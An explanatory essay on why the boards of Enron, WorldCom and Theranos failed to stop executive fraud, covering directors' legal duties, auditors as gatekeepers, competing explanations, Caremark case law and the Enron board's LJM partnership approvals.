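# Board oversight failures at Enron, WorldCom and Theranos

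## What boards and auditors do, and what happened at the three companies

Senior executives at three American companies, Enron, WorldCom and Theranos, deceived investors for years, and the boards of directors failed to stop them despite having full legal authority over them. Enron traded energy, WorldCom carried telephone calls and data, and Theranos sold blood tests. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 and WorldCom in July 2002; Theranos closed in 2018. Investigators, scholars and the directors themselves still disagree about why the boards failed. The disagreement also matters outside company law, wherever one party has power over another that knows more. People who supervise AI systems more capable than themselves may end up in the same position as the boards.

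### What a board may do, and how it learns anything

A board of directors can hire and fire the chief executive, set senior managers' pay, approve or refuse large transactions, and approve the accounts sent to shareholders. Directors owe the company a duty of loyalty, which bars them from putting their own interests first, and a duty of care, which requires them to be diligent. Judges enforce the duty of care lightly. Under the business judgment rule, they leave a good-faith decision alone unless they see fraud, gross negligence or other misconduct. Directors may also act in good faith on information from officers and experts, a right called reliance. Hardly anyone could do the job without this right, because most directors work part-time. Outside directors, who are not company executives, usually have careers elsewhere.

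Directors share responsibility for a company's accounts with its managers and auditors, and complying with accounting rules does not by itself fulfill that responsibility. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) cites a 1969 federal appeals ruling, which held that compliance is evidence of good faith but that the critical test is whether the financial statements as a whole give a fair picture of the company's finances.

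Directors have a few sources of information for forming a view on that. Managers send papers before each meeting and give presentations at it. Committees do much of the detailed work, above all the audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the accounts and deal with the auditors. Internal auditors are employees who check the company's operations and controls. The external auditor is an accounting firm that examines the accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are fair.

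Most of these channels run through management. Managers write the papers and supply the records that the external auditor examines. Internal auditors may answer to the people whose work they check. Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers (2003), in *Report of Investigation*, found that WorldCom's internal auditors reported in part to Scott Sullivan, the finance chief who directed the fraud. The three had joined WorldCom's board after the fraud came out, to investigate it. Enron made internal and external audit less separate by paying its external auditor, Arthur Andersen, to do internal audit work as well.

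### Enron's routine

The way Enron's board spent its time is unusually well documented, because Senate staff interviewed 13 past and present directors in April 2002. The board normally met five times a year, with extra meetings for urgent matters. A regular meeting took two days. Committees met for one to two hours each on the first day, followed by a dinner, and the full board met for one to two hours on the second. Directors typically sat on three committees. If all three met each time, a director spent between 20 and 40 hours a year in scheduled meetings, overseeing a company that reported $100 billion in revenue for 2000. Directors also read materials beforehand, and their estimates of preparation time ranged from two hours to two days per meeting.

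Enron's managers influenced nearly everything the directors saw or heard. Committee chairmen settled the agenda with managers by telephone, and managers then sent out the briefing materials. For the finance committee, which approved transactions of $75 million or more, these included summary sheets on each large deal. Kenneth Lay, who chaired the board and was chief executive for most of the period, usually attended meetings of the executive, finance and audit committees, as did Jeffrey Skilling, the president and later chief executive. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the directors had routine contact with fewer than a dozen senior officers and had no practice of meeting without management. Between meetings, they spoke little to one another or to anyone at Enron or Andersen until October 2001, when the company was already collapsing and the board began to meet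 almost daily.

The one exception was that the audit committee offered Andersen's partners the chance to speak with no managers in the room. This gave the directors at least one way to hear from the auditors without going through management. What the partners said when given that chance matters a good deal for judging both the directors and the auditors.

Enron's board had financial expertise, so a lack of financial training was probably not the main thing that went wrong there. A 1999 study by an accounting body, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, examined 200 cases of fraudulent accounts at public companies and found boards dominated by insiders and weak audit committees that rarely met. At Enron, the chairman of the audit committee, Robert Jaedicke, was a former accounting professor and dean of Stanford's business school. Another member, John Wakeham,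 had professional accounting experience, and only one of the committee's six members appeared to Senate staff to have limited familiarity with complex accounting. The board's votes were nearly always unanimous, and directors could recall two dissents in many years.

### Two kinds of gap

An overseer can lack facts that the executive knows (an information gap) or be unable to judge the facts correctly even with all of them available (a competence gap). People often confuse the two.

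WorldCom's directors did not have the internal figures that Bernard Ebbers, the chief executive, was receiving. Those figures were increasingly at odds with the strong growth he kept promising, and a director with ordinary business experience could have understood them.

Theranos illustrates a competence gap. Mark Pandori, a former laboratory director there, testified at the trial of one of the company's executives that he had run the same tests on its device and on standard machines from other manufacturers. He said the differences in the results were large but did not look large, and that it took an expert to see that they mattered. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that later reviewed the case, agreed that a lay person would not have known whether the differences were significant. Showing those results to a director with no laboratory background would have achieved very little.

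Documents, surprise inspections and private talks with employees can narrow an information gap. With a competence gap, the overseer needs someone else who can judge, and must then decide whom to believe, which may be no easier. In practice the gaps also worsen each other, since someone who does not understand a business often does not know which document to ask for.

Directors who lack expertise in a company's field can still understand some of the evidence about it. Erika Cheung, who joined the Theranos laboratory straight out of college, had no special statistical training. Her job included running samples of known concentration through the device to check its accuracy. By her estimate, the device failed these checks about one time in four, and she concluded that it was highly unreliable. The appeals judges rejected the argument that her testimony about the checks was expert opinion. A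 director who had seen the failure rate could have drawn much the same conclusion, so on this point directors lacked information rather than expertise.

### Enron

Enron began as a traditional energy company with pipelines and power plants. During the 1990s it became a trading house that bought and sold contracts for gas and electricity. Enron had to settle its trades at the end of each day, so it needed large lines of credit. Getting credit on good terms depended on an investment-grade rating. Trading also made profits swing from quarter to quarter, which rating agencies dislike. Managers therefore set out to show less debt and smoother earnings.

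Enron's central lie was that it had sold assets and passed risks to outsiders. The other party was often an off-balance-sheet entity, meaning a legally separate one whose assets and debts Enron left out of its own accounts, even though managers regarded those assets as Enron's. These entities included the LJM partnerships, investment funds that Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran. At its peak, the company apparently had $15 billion to $20 billion tied up in hundreds of complicated financing deals.

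Enron's share price fell during 2001, and Skilling resigned in August after about six months as chief executive. In mid-October, newspapers began to report on the dealings with LJM, and Enron disclosed a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity caused by an accounting error. A rescue merger with a rival, Dynegy, failed in November. The rating agencies then downgraded Enron to below investment grade, and Enron, the seventh-largest public company in the United States, declared bankruptcy on December 2. The following April, it announced that its past accounts were unreliable and that it might have to write down its assets by up to $24 billion.

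A Houston jury convicted Lay and Skilling of fraud and conspiracy in May 2006. Lay died that July, before sentencing, and the judge vacated the conviction because Lay could no longer appeal. Skilling received a sentence of 24 years and four months, which a judge cut to 14 years in 2013 after the Supreme Court narrowed one of the laws behind the conviction. Fastow pleaded guilty, cooperated with prosecutors and received six years.

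### WorldCom

WorldCom grew by buying other telephone companies, and it paid for them largely with its own shares, so the strategy worked only while the share price kept rising. In 1998 it bought MCI, which had more than two and a half times WorldCom's revenue. In 2000 antitrust objections forced it to abandon a merger with Sprint. Ebbers then had to run the companies he had acquired through an industry downturn, and he ran them badly.

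WorldCom pretended that it was still meeting its targets. From 1999 to 2002, its finance staff made more than $9 billion in false or unsupported accounting entries, most of them to reduce reported line costs, the fees WorldCom paid to carry calls and data over other companies' networks. Beresford and colleagues call the method "relatively mundane", and it was mundane compared with Enron's.

Ebbers resigned in April 2002, and within two months the company's internal auditors had found the largest group of false entries. The board dismissed Sullivan at once. On June 25, 2002, WorldCom announced that it had wrongly moved $3.852 billion of costs out of its expenses, and it filed for bankruptcy less than a month later. Further searching turned up another $3.831 billion in improperly reported earnings. The company also wrote off about $80 billion of the book value of its assets.

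The investigating directors could not interview Ebbers or Sullivan. They concluded that Ebbers knew of some of the practices that inflated revenue, but they had no direct evidence that he knew about the moved costs. Sullivan later pleaded guilty and testified that he had told Ebbers about the costs. In March 2005 a jury in New York convicted Ebbers of fraud and conspiracy. The judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. He served about 13 years before a court released him on health grounds in December 2019, and he died weeks later. Sullivan was sentenced to five years, and the controller, David Myers, to a year and a day.

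Congress responded to the two collapses with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, a law on the accounts and audits of public companies. It required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify the accounts personally and put independent audit committees in charge of hiring the external auditor. It also barred auditors from selling most consulting and internal audit work to the companies they audit, and set up a national body to inspect audit firms.

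### Theranos

Most of that law did not apply to Theranos, because it never sold shares to the public. Elizabeth Holmes founded the company in 2003 and ran it until 2018. Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, her romantic partner at the time, joined in 2009 and became president and chief operating officer. They told investors and patients that Theranos could run fast, accurate and cheap tests on a drop of blood from a fingertip, and in the fall of 2013 the company began offering tests in Walgreens pharmacies. Their central lie was that the technology worked as they described. The laboratory ran only twelve kinds of test on the one Theranos device it ever used for patients, and did the rest on other manufacturers' machines.

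Theranos's controller testified that the company had no revenue in 2012 or 2013, and that it lost $57 million the first year and $92 million the second. One investor recalled Holmes and Balwani saying that the company had earned $200 million from the Department of Defense.

Press reports in late 2015 exposed the limits of Theranos's technology. Around the same time, federal inspectors made an unannounced visit and concluded that the laboratory's failings put patients in "immediate jeopardy". The company later voided every patient result from its own device. It shut down in September 2018, three months after prosecutors announced criminal charges.

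In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes on four counts of defrauding investors, acquitted her on four counts concerning patients and could not agree on three others. Another jury convicted Balwani on all twelve counts that July, including those concerning patients. The judge sentenced Holmes to 135 months in prison and Balwani to 155, and ordered them jointly to repay $452 million.

Both defendants appealed, and in February 2025 a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel upheld the convictions, sentences and repayment order in *USA v. Holmes* (Nguyen, 2025). The panel agreed with the defendants that some former laboratory staff had in effect given expert opinions while testifying as ordinary witnesses, but held that the error was harmless. On December 22, 2025, the court issued an amended opinion with the same outcome and refused to rehear the case.

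Balwani petitioned the Supreme Court in May 2026. In the *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, his lawyer, Coopersmith, argued that prosecutors had relied on an investor's false recollection of what Holmes said on a recorded call, and that the appeals judges had excused the missing check on expert testimony merely because the witnesses had good credentials. The Supreme Court's docket, *Ramesh Sunny Balwani, Petitioner v. United States* (2026), shows that the government waived its right to respond and that the petition was scheduled for discussion on September 28. The justices declined to hear the case, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*.

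Holmes asked for a commutation in January 2026, according to ABC News' *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence* (2026). As of September 2026, she was scheduled to move to a halfway house in Texas on August 23, 2027, according to ABC News' *Elizabeth Holmes scheduled to move to halfway house in August 2027* (2026).

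## Four explanations of why the boards failed

Juries convicted Ebbers, Skilling, Holmes and Balwani of fraud, but they did not have to decide why the directors had failed to stop them. There are four main explanations: that managers deceived the directors, that the directors did not act on what they already knew, that the outside professionals they relied on failed them, and that pay and power made the failure likely from the start. Most of the argument has been about Enron, whose directors defended themselves publicly and at length. The explanations are partly compatible, and some writers hold more than one.

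### Managers deceived the directors

Five past and present Enron directors testified to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations on May 7, 2002. Herbert Winokur, who chaired the finance committee, called being a director "a part-time job" and said no one could criticize directors for failing to fix problems that others had concealed from them. He had also served on the board's committee investigating the collapse, and he told the senators he disagreed with some of its conclusions about the directors.

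John Duncan, the longest-serving director, argued that nobody could direct a company of Enron's size without relying on what its officers reported. Enron had more than 20,000 employees, including over 200 lawyers writing contracts and over 400 accountants. The directors also denied that they had relied on managers blindly. They had created the post of chief risk officer, with a staff of nearly 100, partly so that someone would bring them bad news. When they let Fastow run a second LJM partnership, they also required the chief risk officer to approve each deal, and they later ordered quarterly reviews. Managers told them that these controls were working. The directors could also refuse managers, as they did in September 2001 when they declined to approve the purchase of two paper mills for more than $300 million.

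Duncan listed what managers had kept from the board, including an $800 million refinancing of the Raptors, entities that Enron used for hedging, and years of trouble at Chewco, an off-balance-sheet entity. In August 2001, managers were still reporting that earnings were up and the balance sheet was stable. Duncan concluded that one honest officer, employee or auditor would have saved Enron by speaking to one director, but that more questions, more controls or simpler financing would not have saved it.

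That conclusion goes well beyond the claim that managers lied, which nearly everyone accepts. The Senate subcommittee itself found that managers had misled the directors in some instances. The dispute is about whether the lies left the directors helpless.

Robert Jaedicke, who chaired Enron's audit committee, made the best case for the directors. He quoted Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, who had sat on many audit committees and said he had not known what to ask a finance chief to find out what was wrong, "and he was not about to tell me." Jaedicke also quoted a 1999 letter by the investor Warren Buffett, but it helps the directors less than he seems to have thought. Buffett wrote that a committee meeting for a few hours several times a year would not catch anything the outside auditors missed, so it should make sure that the auditors did their job and did not become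 subservient to managers. A committee can do even that narrower job badly, and Enron's board had let its auditor, Andersen, sell the company other services alongside the audit.

Duncan's hope for one honest insider also looks optimistic. The Congressional Research Service's *Barriers to Corporate Fraud* discusses "control fraud", in which top managers direct or abet the wrongdoing. Abusive practices may then become normal within the company, and employees, directors and auditors may find it easier to go along than to take a stand that could ruin them. A board may therefore wait a long time for someone to come forward.

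### The directors neglected what they knew

In February 2002 a special committee of Enron's own board, chaired by the law school dean William Powers, gave the first major statement of the opposite view, that the board had failed in its oversight duties. The Powers Committee held managers primarily responsible, but said that a more aggressive and vigilant board could and should have prevented the abuses or detected them earlier. Five months later the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations went further, finding that the directors had "knowingly allowed" high-risk accounting, and that they saw numerous signs of questionable practices over several years and "chose to ignore them".

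The Powers Committee and the senators made different accusations, which people often confuse. The Powers Committee accused the directors of carelessly missing what a better board would have found. The senators accused them of knowing and going along, which is much more serious and harder to prove. High-risk accounting is not necessarily false, and a director can accept the risk without knowing of any falsehood.

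The senators relied mostly on the board's own papers. Their staff listed more than a dozen incidents over three years that should have worried the directors. Many came from presentations to the board or its committees, and in several cases the directors had voted to approve the deals, so managers had not hidden the existence of those deals from them. Two outside witnesses were especially critical of the directors' calm when Andersen told them the accounting was risky. Robert Campbell, a former chairman of the oil company Sunoco, said the board was unlike any he had ever seen or heard of. Charles Elson, a specialist in corporate governance, said the warning should have led to many questions and perhaps an outside second opinion.

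All 13 directors whom Senate staff interviewed rejected the Powers Committee's conclusion, and the five who testified accepted no responsibility. The senators took this as further evidence that the directors did not understand their duties. It is weak evidence, because people facing lawsuits have good reason to admit nothing.

Hindsight is a more serious problem for the case against the directors. After Enron collapsed, the staff picked the incidents out of several years of board papers. One was the jump in revenue from $40 billion to $100 billion in a single year, which looked to most people at the time like success. A list of warning signs is much weaker evidence without some idea of how often honest companies show the same signs. But this objection does not help the directors much where the auditors had singled out an area as risky at the time.

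### The gatekeepers failed

A gatekeeper is an outside professional, such as an auditor or lawyer, who can stop wrongdoing by withholding an approval that others rely on. Gatekeepers vouch for information that investors cannot easily check. Investors trust them because they deal with many companies over many years and have a reputation to lose.

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, argued in *Understanding Enron* (2002) that the collapse was mainly about gatekeepers. He thought Enron's governance was too peculiar to prove anything about boards in general, but that the failure of its gatekeepers was typical of the period. During the 1990s, the expected legal cost to gatekeepers of going along with managers' misbehavior fell, while the expected benefits rose. Companies then did more to manage their reported earnings, and more of them later had to restate their accounts. In a 2002 interview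 with Multinational Monitor, Coffee said that some managers will always overstate income, and that the question is why the gatekeepers failed to detect it.

Coffee applied the argument to directors in a 2006 book, *Gatekeepers*, which Fox (2008) reviewed at length in *Gatekeeper Failures*. "All boards of directors are prisoners of their gatekeepers," Coffee wrote, and no board can outperform its professional advisers, however able its members are. Financial scandals multiplied suddenly between 2001 and 2003, so he reasoned that whatever caused them must have been getting worse beforehand. He looked past the boards because he thought they had only improved between 1980 and 2000.

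The timing argument is good, but it explains a wave of scandals better than it explains any single one. Boards in general may have been improving while Enron's was unusually poor. The argument also depends on what counts as improvement. The number of outside directors and the quality of committee charters are easy to measure, and Enron did well on both.

Coffee's claim is also consistent with a board doing much worse than its advisers, because their quality sets only an upper limit on how well the board can do. If an auditor warns the directors and they do nothing, the auditor has still informed them. So the gatekeeper explanation of Enron depends heavily on what Andersen told the audit committee, and the Senate investigators heard conflicting accounts of that from Jaedicke and from Andersen's lawyers.

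Merritt Fox, a colleague of Coffee's at Columbia, liked the book but found a tension in it. Shareholders should in theory be the gatekeepers' real clients, but they are too scattered to act together, so managers hired and fired most of the gatekeepers. Fox argued that if the main harm were that outside directors lacked information, the solution would be simple, because directors are a small group who can act together and could take over the hiring. He thought gatekeeper failure did broader damage, because shareholders' votes, hostile takeovers and share-based pay are all supposed to discipline managers, and each works less well when investors have poor information.

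### Pay and power made failure likely

Jeffrey Gordon, another Columbia law professor, put less weight on formal improvements. Gordon (2002), in *What Enron Means for the Management and Control of the Modern Business*, called Enron's board "a splendid board on paper". All but two of its members were outsiders, most had relevant experience, and the audit committee had the power to hire its own accountants and lawyers. Yet various side payments, long service and familiarity had undermined the independence of virtually every member. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that several directors had close personal relationships with Lay, and that Enron valued each director's pay for 2000 at about $350,000, more than twice the average at large public companies.

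In Gordon's account, such ties can discourage dissent without any bribe or threat. Managers cannot easily punish dissent by dropping a director or firing an auditor, because doing so is public and leads people to ask questions. But hardly anyone notices if they stop the company's donations to a hospital that a director cares about, or do not renew a consulting contract. Gordon called these "low-visibility sanctions". Managers can also use them against an auditor that sells consulting to the company it audits, so the same mechanism could explain silence among both directors and gatekeepers.

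Pay also affected what executives wanted to hide. A stock option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. It gains value if the share price rises but cannot be worth less than nothing. Suppose an executive has options to buy at $50. The company can choose a safe plan that will take the share price to $55 or a gamble with even odds of $80 or $20. Shareholders should prefer the safe plan, because the gamble leaves them with an average of $50 a share. But the executive gains $5 a share from the safe plan and an average of $15 from the gamble. False accounts can be worth even more to an executive who sells before anyone finds out. Gordon thought that large grants of options had encouraged both fraud and excessive risk at Enron. Directors paid in shares gained from watching managers closely but lost money if they uncovered something embarrassing.

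Gordon (2003), in *Governance Failures of the Enron Board and the New Information Order*, gave a more specific diagnosis. The board had approved disclosures too opaque for the stock market to judge the company, had approved pay that depended heavily on the share price, and was unwilling to monitor the business intensively. Any one of these might have been tolerable without the others. Gordon pointed out that buyout firms and venture capitalists also invest in companies about which public markets have little information, but they compensate by monitoring vigorously. Theranos fits that comparison poorly, because it relied on private investors and its fraud still lasted for years.

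Even independent, well-informed directors can lack power. A founder with enough votes can outvote the board, as Holmes could at Theranos, and directors can then only try to persuade the founder or resign.

The main weakness of this explanation is that it fits too many companies. Stock options and friendly directors were common in American business in the 1990s, and most companies that had them did not collapse in fraud. Incentives may explain why there were more frauds, but not why a particular board missed one. Coffee accepted much of the argument about incentives. In a speech reported by Knowledge at Wharton, he said that linking pay and corporate control to share prices had created pressure to inflate earnings, while gatekeepers had their own reasons to look away.

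### How much the law expects directors to know

Enron was incorporated in Oregon and WorldCom in Georgia, so only Theranos's board was formally subject to Delaware law. But Delaware's judges have developed much of the American law on directors' duties, and courts elsewhere often look to their rulings.

The business judgment rule protects decisions, such as the Enron board's vote to let Fastow run LJM. It is less help to directors who never made a decision because they did not know there was a problem. Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law protects some of these directors through a right of reliance, which covers the company's records and reports from its officers, employees and board committees. Directors may also rely on outside experts if they reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence and the company chose the expert with reasonable care. Jaedicke was claiming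 this kind of protection when he told the senators that the directors "were entitled to rely" on what they received. However, directors who have learned something that contradicts a report can no longer rely on it in good faith, so much of the dispute about Enron is over whether its directors had learned such a thing.

Directors also have a duty to monitor, which dates from the *Caremark* ruling of Delaware's Court of Chancery in 1996. The state's Supreme Court endorsed it in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports serious legal and compliance risks to them, and then to oversee it. They breach this duty if they set up no reporting system, or if they have one and consciously fail to monitor it.

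The court treated such a breach as disloyalty rather than carelessness. As The National Law Review (2025) explains, companies almost universally shield their directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty. Shareholders seeking damages from directors therefore have to show bad faith, which Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) defines as "a conscious dereliction of duty".

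For years, judges dismissed nearly all such claims before trial. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made dismissal less certain. It concerned Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. *Stockholder Suit Against Blue Bell Revived* (Pusey, 2019) reported that the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reinstated the suit because the alleged facts supported an inference that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. In February 2026, the suit became the first *Caremark* claim to reach trial. After the trial ended in late March, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) still called a win for the directors highly probable, although their testimony about how the company reported problems had surprised the court.

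Other recent rulings have gone both ways. In September 2025 a Delaware judge let claims proceed against the former chief executive and former chief scientific officer of the drugmaker Teligent. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*, the shareholders alleged that the two officers were responsible for compliance with Food and Drug Administration rules and had failed to report known regulatory problems to the board. A duty of this kind falls on the people Duncan blamed at Enron. In January 2026 a claim over sexual misconduct also survived, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026) reported. But in *Marchner v. B. Riley Financial*, the court held that directors' oversight duties concern the company's own compliance and not misconduct by third parties, according to Sidley's *Bad Investments, Not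 Bad Faith*.

The most restrictive of these rulings came on August 13, 2026, in a suit against Boeing's directors. A door plug had blown out of a 737-9 in midair in January 2024, and shareholders argued that the board had ignored repeated warnings about manufacturing. According to Wachtell Lipton's (2026) summary of the decision, directors must know that they are failing in their duties to be liable, and even gross negligence is not enough. The judge refused to treat nearly every update on manufacturing risk as an ignored warning, since that would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty. A warning sign must also be "sufficiently similar" to the harm that follows. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* describes this view as narrower than the one taken in other recent cases.

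By that standard, the Powers Committee's findings about Enron's directors would not come close to making them liable. The senators' charge that the directors knowingly accepted risky accounting might be enough, if doing so amounts to knowingly neglecting a duty. The similarity test might not be much of an obstacle, because Andersen's warnings and the collapse both concerned accounting. But Jaedicke's testimony that the auditors also said they were comfortable would be a strong defense against a claim of bad faith. Winokur and the Powers Committee could both be right, because a board can meet its legal duties and still be a poor safeguard against fraud.

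### What the directors paid

Directors of large companies seldom pay anything themselves, and insurers have funded many settlements of oversight claims, as Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) notes. Enron and WorldCom were exceptions. In January 2005, ten former Enron directors agreed to pay $13 million of their own money toward a $168 million settlement with shareholders, and insurers covered the rest. That March, twelve former WorldCom directors settled for about $61 million, including $24.75 million of their own money. The Enron directors who contributed paid an average of $1.3 million, or almost four years of board pay at the 2000 rate, and the WorldCom directors paid an average of about $2 million.

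These were settlements of class actions under federal securities law, which can be much harsher on directors than the duty to monitor. Directors who sign the registration statement for a share or bond issue are liable for false statements in it unless they can prove due diligence. For audited accounts, they must prove that they believed the figures and had no reasonable ground to doubt them. The settlements included no finding that the directors were at fault, so they help little in choosing among the explanations.

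### Where the explanations part

The deception and neglect explanations differ on which facts reached the directors and when, and on what would have happened if directors had asked more questions. Managers who had lied in a presentation could lie again in reply, so more questions might have helped only if someone else could check the answers. The result could well vary by company, since Enron's directors voted for the LJM deals, while WorldCom's did not vote to move line costs out of expenses.

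The gatekeeper explanation depends on what the auditors knew and whether they told the board. If they knew about the problems and kept quiet, they failed the board, but if they gave a clear warning, the board was at least partly at fault. They may also have known no more than the directors did, in which case managers deceived both.

The effect of directors' pay and ties is the hardest to test. The ideal test would compare the independent directors on a board with the others, but at Enron almost every director had some tie to the company, and the votes were nearly always unanimous.

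The proposed remedies differ accordingly. If Duncan was right, the most useful reform would be a safe way for employees and auditors to reach directors directly, with penalties for managers who withhold information. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations wanted directors to ban high-risk accounting and any dealings between a company and businesses that its senior staff own or run. Coffee proposed that an outside lawyer certify each company's regular disclosures. Fox preferred an investment bank for this role, with limited liability if it failed to investigate properly.

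Gordon proposed "trustee directors" for the audit committee. They would choose their own successors, receive a flat fee not tied to profits or the share price, and accept no side payments. Gordon preferred this to heavier legal liability, which might discourage qualified people from serving on boards. Trustee directors would be freer to challenge managers, but no better able to judge the information they received. A trustee director at Theranos with no laboratory background would still have needed an expert to interpret the test comparisons.

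## Enron: what the directors were told and what they approved

Investigators could check Herbert Winokur's claim that Enron's problems were "concealed from us" against the board's minutes, its briefing papers and the corporate secretary's handwritten notes. The claim is partly right, because managers hid important facts, above all who owned the entities Enron traded with and how much those owners made. But they did not hide the conflict of interest behind most of the abuses, and the directors approved it three times. Managers did not volunteer many other facts, but a director could have learned them by asking for a single document.

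### Andersen's risk ratings

On February 7, 1999, the audit committee met in London at the start of a company trip to inspect operations in England and India. Jaedicke chaired the meeting, which lasted about 90 minutes. Lay and Skilling attended, along with four representatives of Andersen. One was David Duncan, who led Andersen's work for Enron and should not be confused with the director John Duncan.

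Andersen gave the committee a one-page table covering four areas of Enron's accounting: highly structured transactions, the commodity and equity portfolio, purchase accounting, and balance sheet issues. Andersen rated each area high, medium or low for risk in the accounting judgments, risk in the disclosure judgments, and the risk that the rules would change. Every area had at least one "high".

When Andersen partner David Duncan explained the page of ratings to the directors, he spoke from a longer list of nine practices, which they did not receive. He had noted on the list that Andersen was "on board" with all nine, but that many "push limits" and that others could take a different view of them. Thomas Bauer, another Andersen partner at the meeting, confirmed through his lawyer in May 2002 that the note reflected the discussion. According to the lawyer's letter, Andersen had described some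 areas as pushing the limits or "at the edge".

Jaedicke remembered the briefings differently. He told the senators that the directors had known Enron was engaged in "high-risk and innovative transactions", and that David Duncan had often said they were complex and needed careful judgment, but he did not recall hearing that the accounting pushed limits. He said that when the committee asked Andersen about the transactions, even with no managers in the room, Andersen usually said it was comfortable with them.

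Both sides had reasons to remember what suited them, since Andersen was a defendant in a criminal case over Enron and the directors were facing lawsuits. But their accounts differ little. David Duncan's own note combined approval with a warning, and a director could easily have remembered only the approval. Nobody claims that Andersen recommended a change, and no director objected, asked for a second opinion or called for more cautious accounting.

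The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that Andersen gave similar briefings once or twice a year until 2001. In May 2000, for example, David Duncan listed structured transactions and dealings with related parties among the areas with inherent risks. The directors therefore knew which parts of the accounts worried their auditor. But Andersen told them the accounting was hard to judge, and it still gave Enron a clean opinion every year.

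On February 12, 2001, Andersen's David Duncan told the committee that the firm had found no material weaknesses, although he had attended an internal Andersen meeting about LJM's problems a week earlier. The Powers Committee heard that the directors also met Andersen's partners alone that day and asked whether they had any concerns, but it found no evidence that the partners mentioned LJM.

The directors also left themselves little time to ask about details. The bankruptcy court appointed Neal Batson to investigate Enron's dealings with off-balance-sheet entities. According to his *Final Report of Neal Batson, Court-Appointed Examiner* (2003), the audit committee took an hour and ten minutes in February 2000 to hear Andersen's report, approve the annual accounts, review the LJM deals and handle six other matters. Batson suggested questions that required no training in accounting, such as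 which figures depended on Andersen's difficult judgments, how much money was at stake, and what would happen if someone else judged differently. He found no record of any meaningful discussion of such questions.

### Three votes for LJM

Enron's code of conduct barred employees from profiting personally from a company that did business with Enron. The chief executive could make an exception if it would not harm Enron. Lay made one for Fastow and asked the board to ratify it, although the company's rules did not require a board vote. Andersen had apparently insisted on one.

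The directors received the proposal for the first partnership, LJM1, by fax three days before a special telephone meeting on June 28, 1999. Fastow would manage LJM1 and own part of it. Its first deal would protect Enron against a fall in the value of Enron's shares in Rhythms NetConnections, an internet company. Enron had bought the shares for $10 million, and they were by then worth about $300 million. Managers told the directors that the protection would cost Enron nothing.

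The finance committee normally examined such proposals first but had not seen this one. During the one-hour meeting, the directors also considered a major stock split, more shares for the employee compensation plan, a new corporate jet and an investment in a Middle Eastern power plant, and Lay discussed a reorganization of the company.

The directors later gave several reasons for moving so quickly. Jaedicke said Enron wanted the protection in place before the quarter ended two days later. Others said they had seen LJM1 as a single low-risk deal that an outside accounting firm had found fair. But according to the written presentation, LJM1 might also buy other assets from Enron, and it later did. The accounting firm, PricewaterhouseCoopers, did not deliver its opinion until August, seven weeks after the vote. The Powers Committee accepted that the directors had understood an opinion was coming,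 so they may have relied on one that did not yet exist.

The board took more care over LJM2, a partnership that would buy assets from Enron regularly. Managers argued that Fastow already knew the assets, so he could buy them faster and at less cost than a stranger. The Powers Committee considered this a legitimate potential advantage but condemned the arrangement as a whole. The finance committee approved the plan on October 11, 1999, after what Winokur called "a vigorous discussion", and the full board approved it the next day.

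The next day, the investment bank Merrill Lynch released LJM2's offering memorandum, which invited people to invest. No director recalled asking for or reading it. Robert Belfer received a copy in the mail as a potential investor and threw it away unread. Winokur said the finance committee had relied on Enron's law firm, Vinson & Elkins, to point out any problems.

The memorandum named two more Enron finance officers, Michael Kopper and Ben Glisan, as principals of LJM2. Both worked for Fastow, and neither had permission under the code of conduct. The memorandum also promoted the officers' inside access to Enron's information and deals as a reason to invest. Fastow had told the directors that his knowledge of Enron's assets would benefit Enron, but he was offering outside investors the same knowledge as a benefit to them.

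In October 2000 the board approved a third partnership, LJM3, with even less debate. It never began operating.

The three outside experts at the Senate hearing could not recall an arrangement like LJM at any other public company. Robert Campbell, the former Sunoco chairman, told Senate staff that he would have voted against it and, if outvoted, resigned the next day. Most of the Enron directors still defended their decision in 2002 and said they would support a similar arrangement elsewhere with suitable controls. Their defense of the LJM votes therefore depends heavily on the controls.

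### Who was reviewing the deals

The board set almost no controls for LJM1 because the directors thought they were approving terms already agreed. They specified only that Lay and Skilling represent Enron if those terms changed. The terms did change, and LJM1's payment rose from $50 million to $64 million. The Powers Committee found no evidence that either man knew about or approved the changes.

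The board relied on Richard Causey, the chief accounting officer, and Richard Buy, the chief risk officer, to review and approve every LJM2 deal. Causey later said he had mainly checked whether the right people in the business units had signed, and Buy said he had mainly assessed Enron's risk. Neither judged whether a deal as a whole was fair to Enron. They also had no procedure for identifying every LJM deal, and some never reached them.

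In October 2000 Fastow told the finance committee that Skilling also approved every deal. According to the minutes, Skilling was at the meeting, but he later said he might have been out of the room at that point. He also testified that he had no duty to approve the deals. He told the Powers Committee that he would sign if Causey and Buy had signed, but he often did not sign. Jordan Mintz, the chief lawyer in Fastow's finance group, tried several times to get Skilling's signature on particular deals and failed.

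The directors relied on Skilling, Causey and Buy, while Skilling relied on Causey and Buy, and Causey relied on the business units. The directors assumed the units would bargain hard because the prices affected the units' own results. But in at least 13 deals with LJM2, Enron's negotiators reported directly or indirectly to Fastow, so the last real check on those deals was a negotiation between his partnership and his subordinates.

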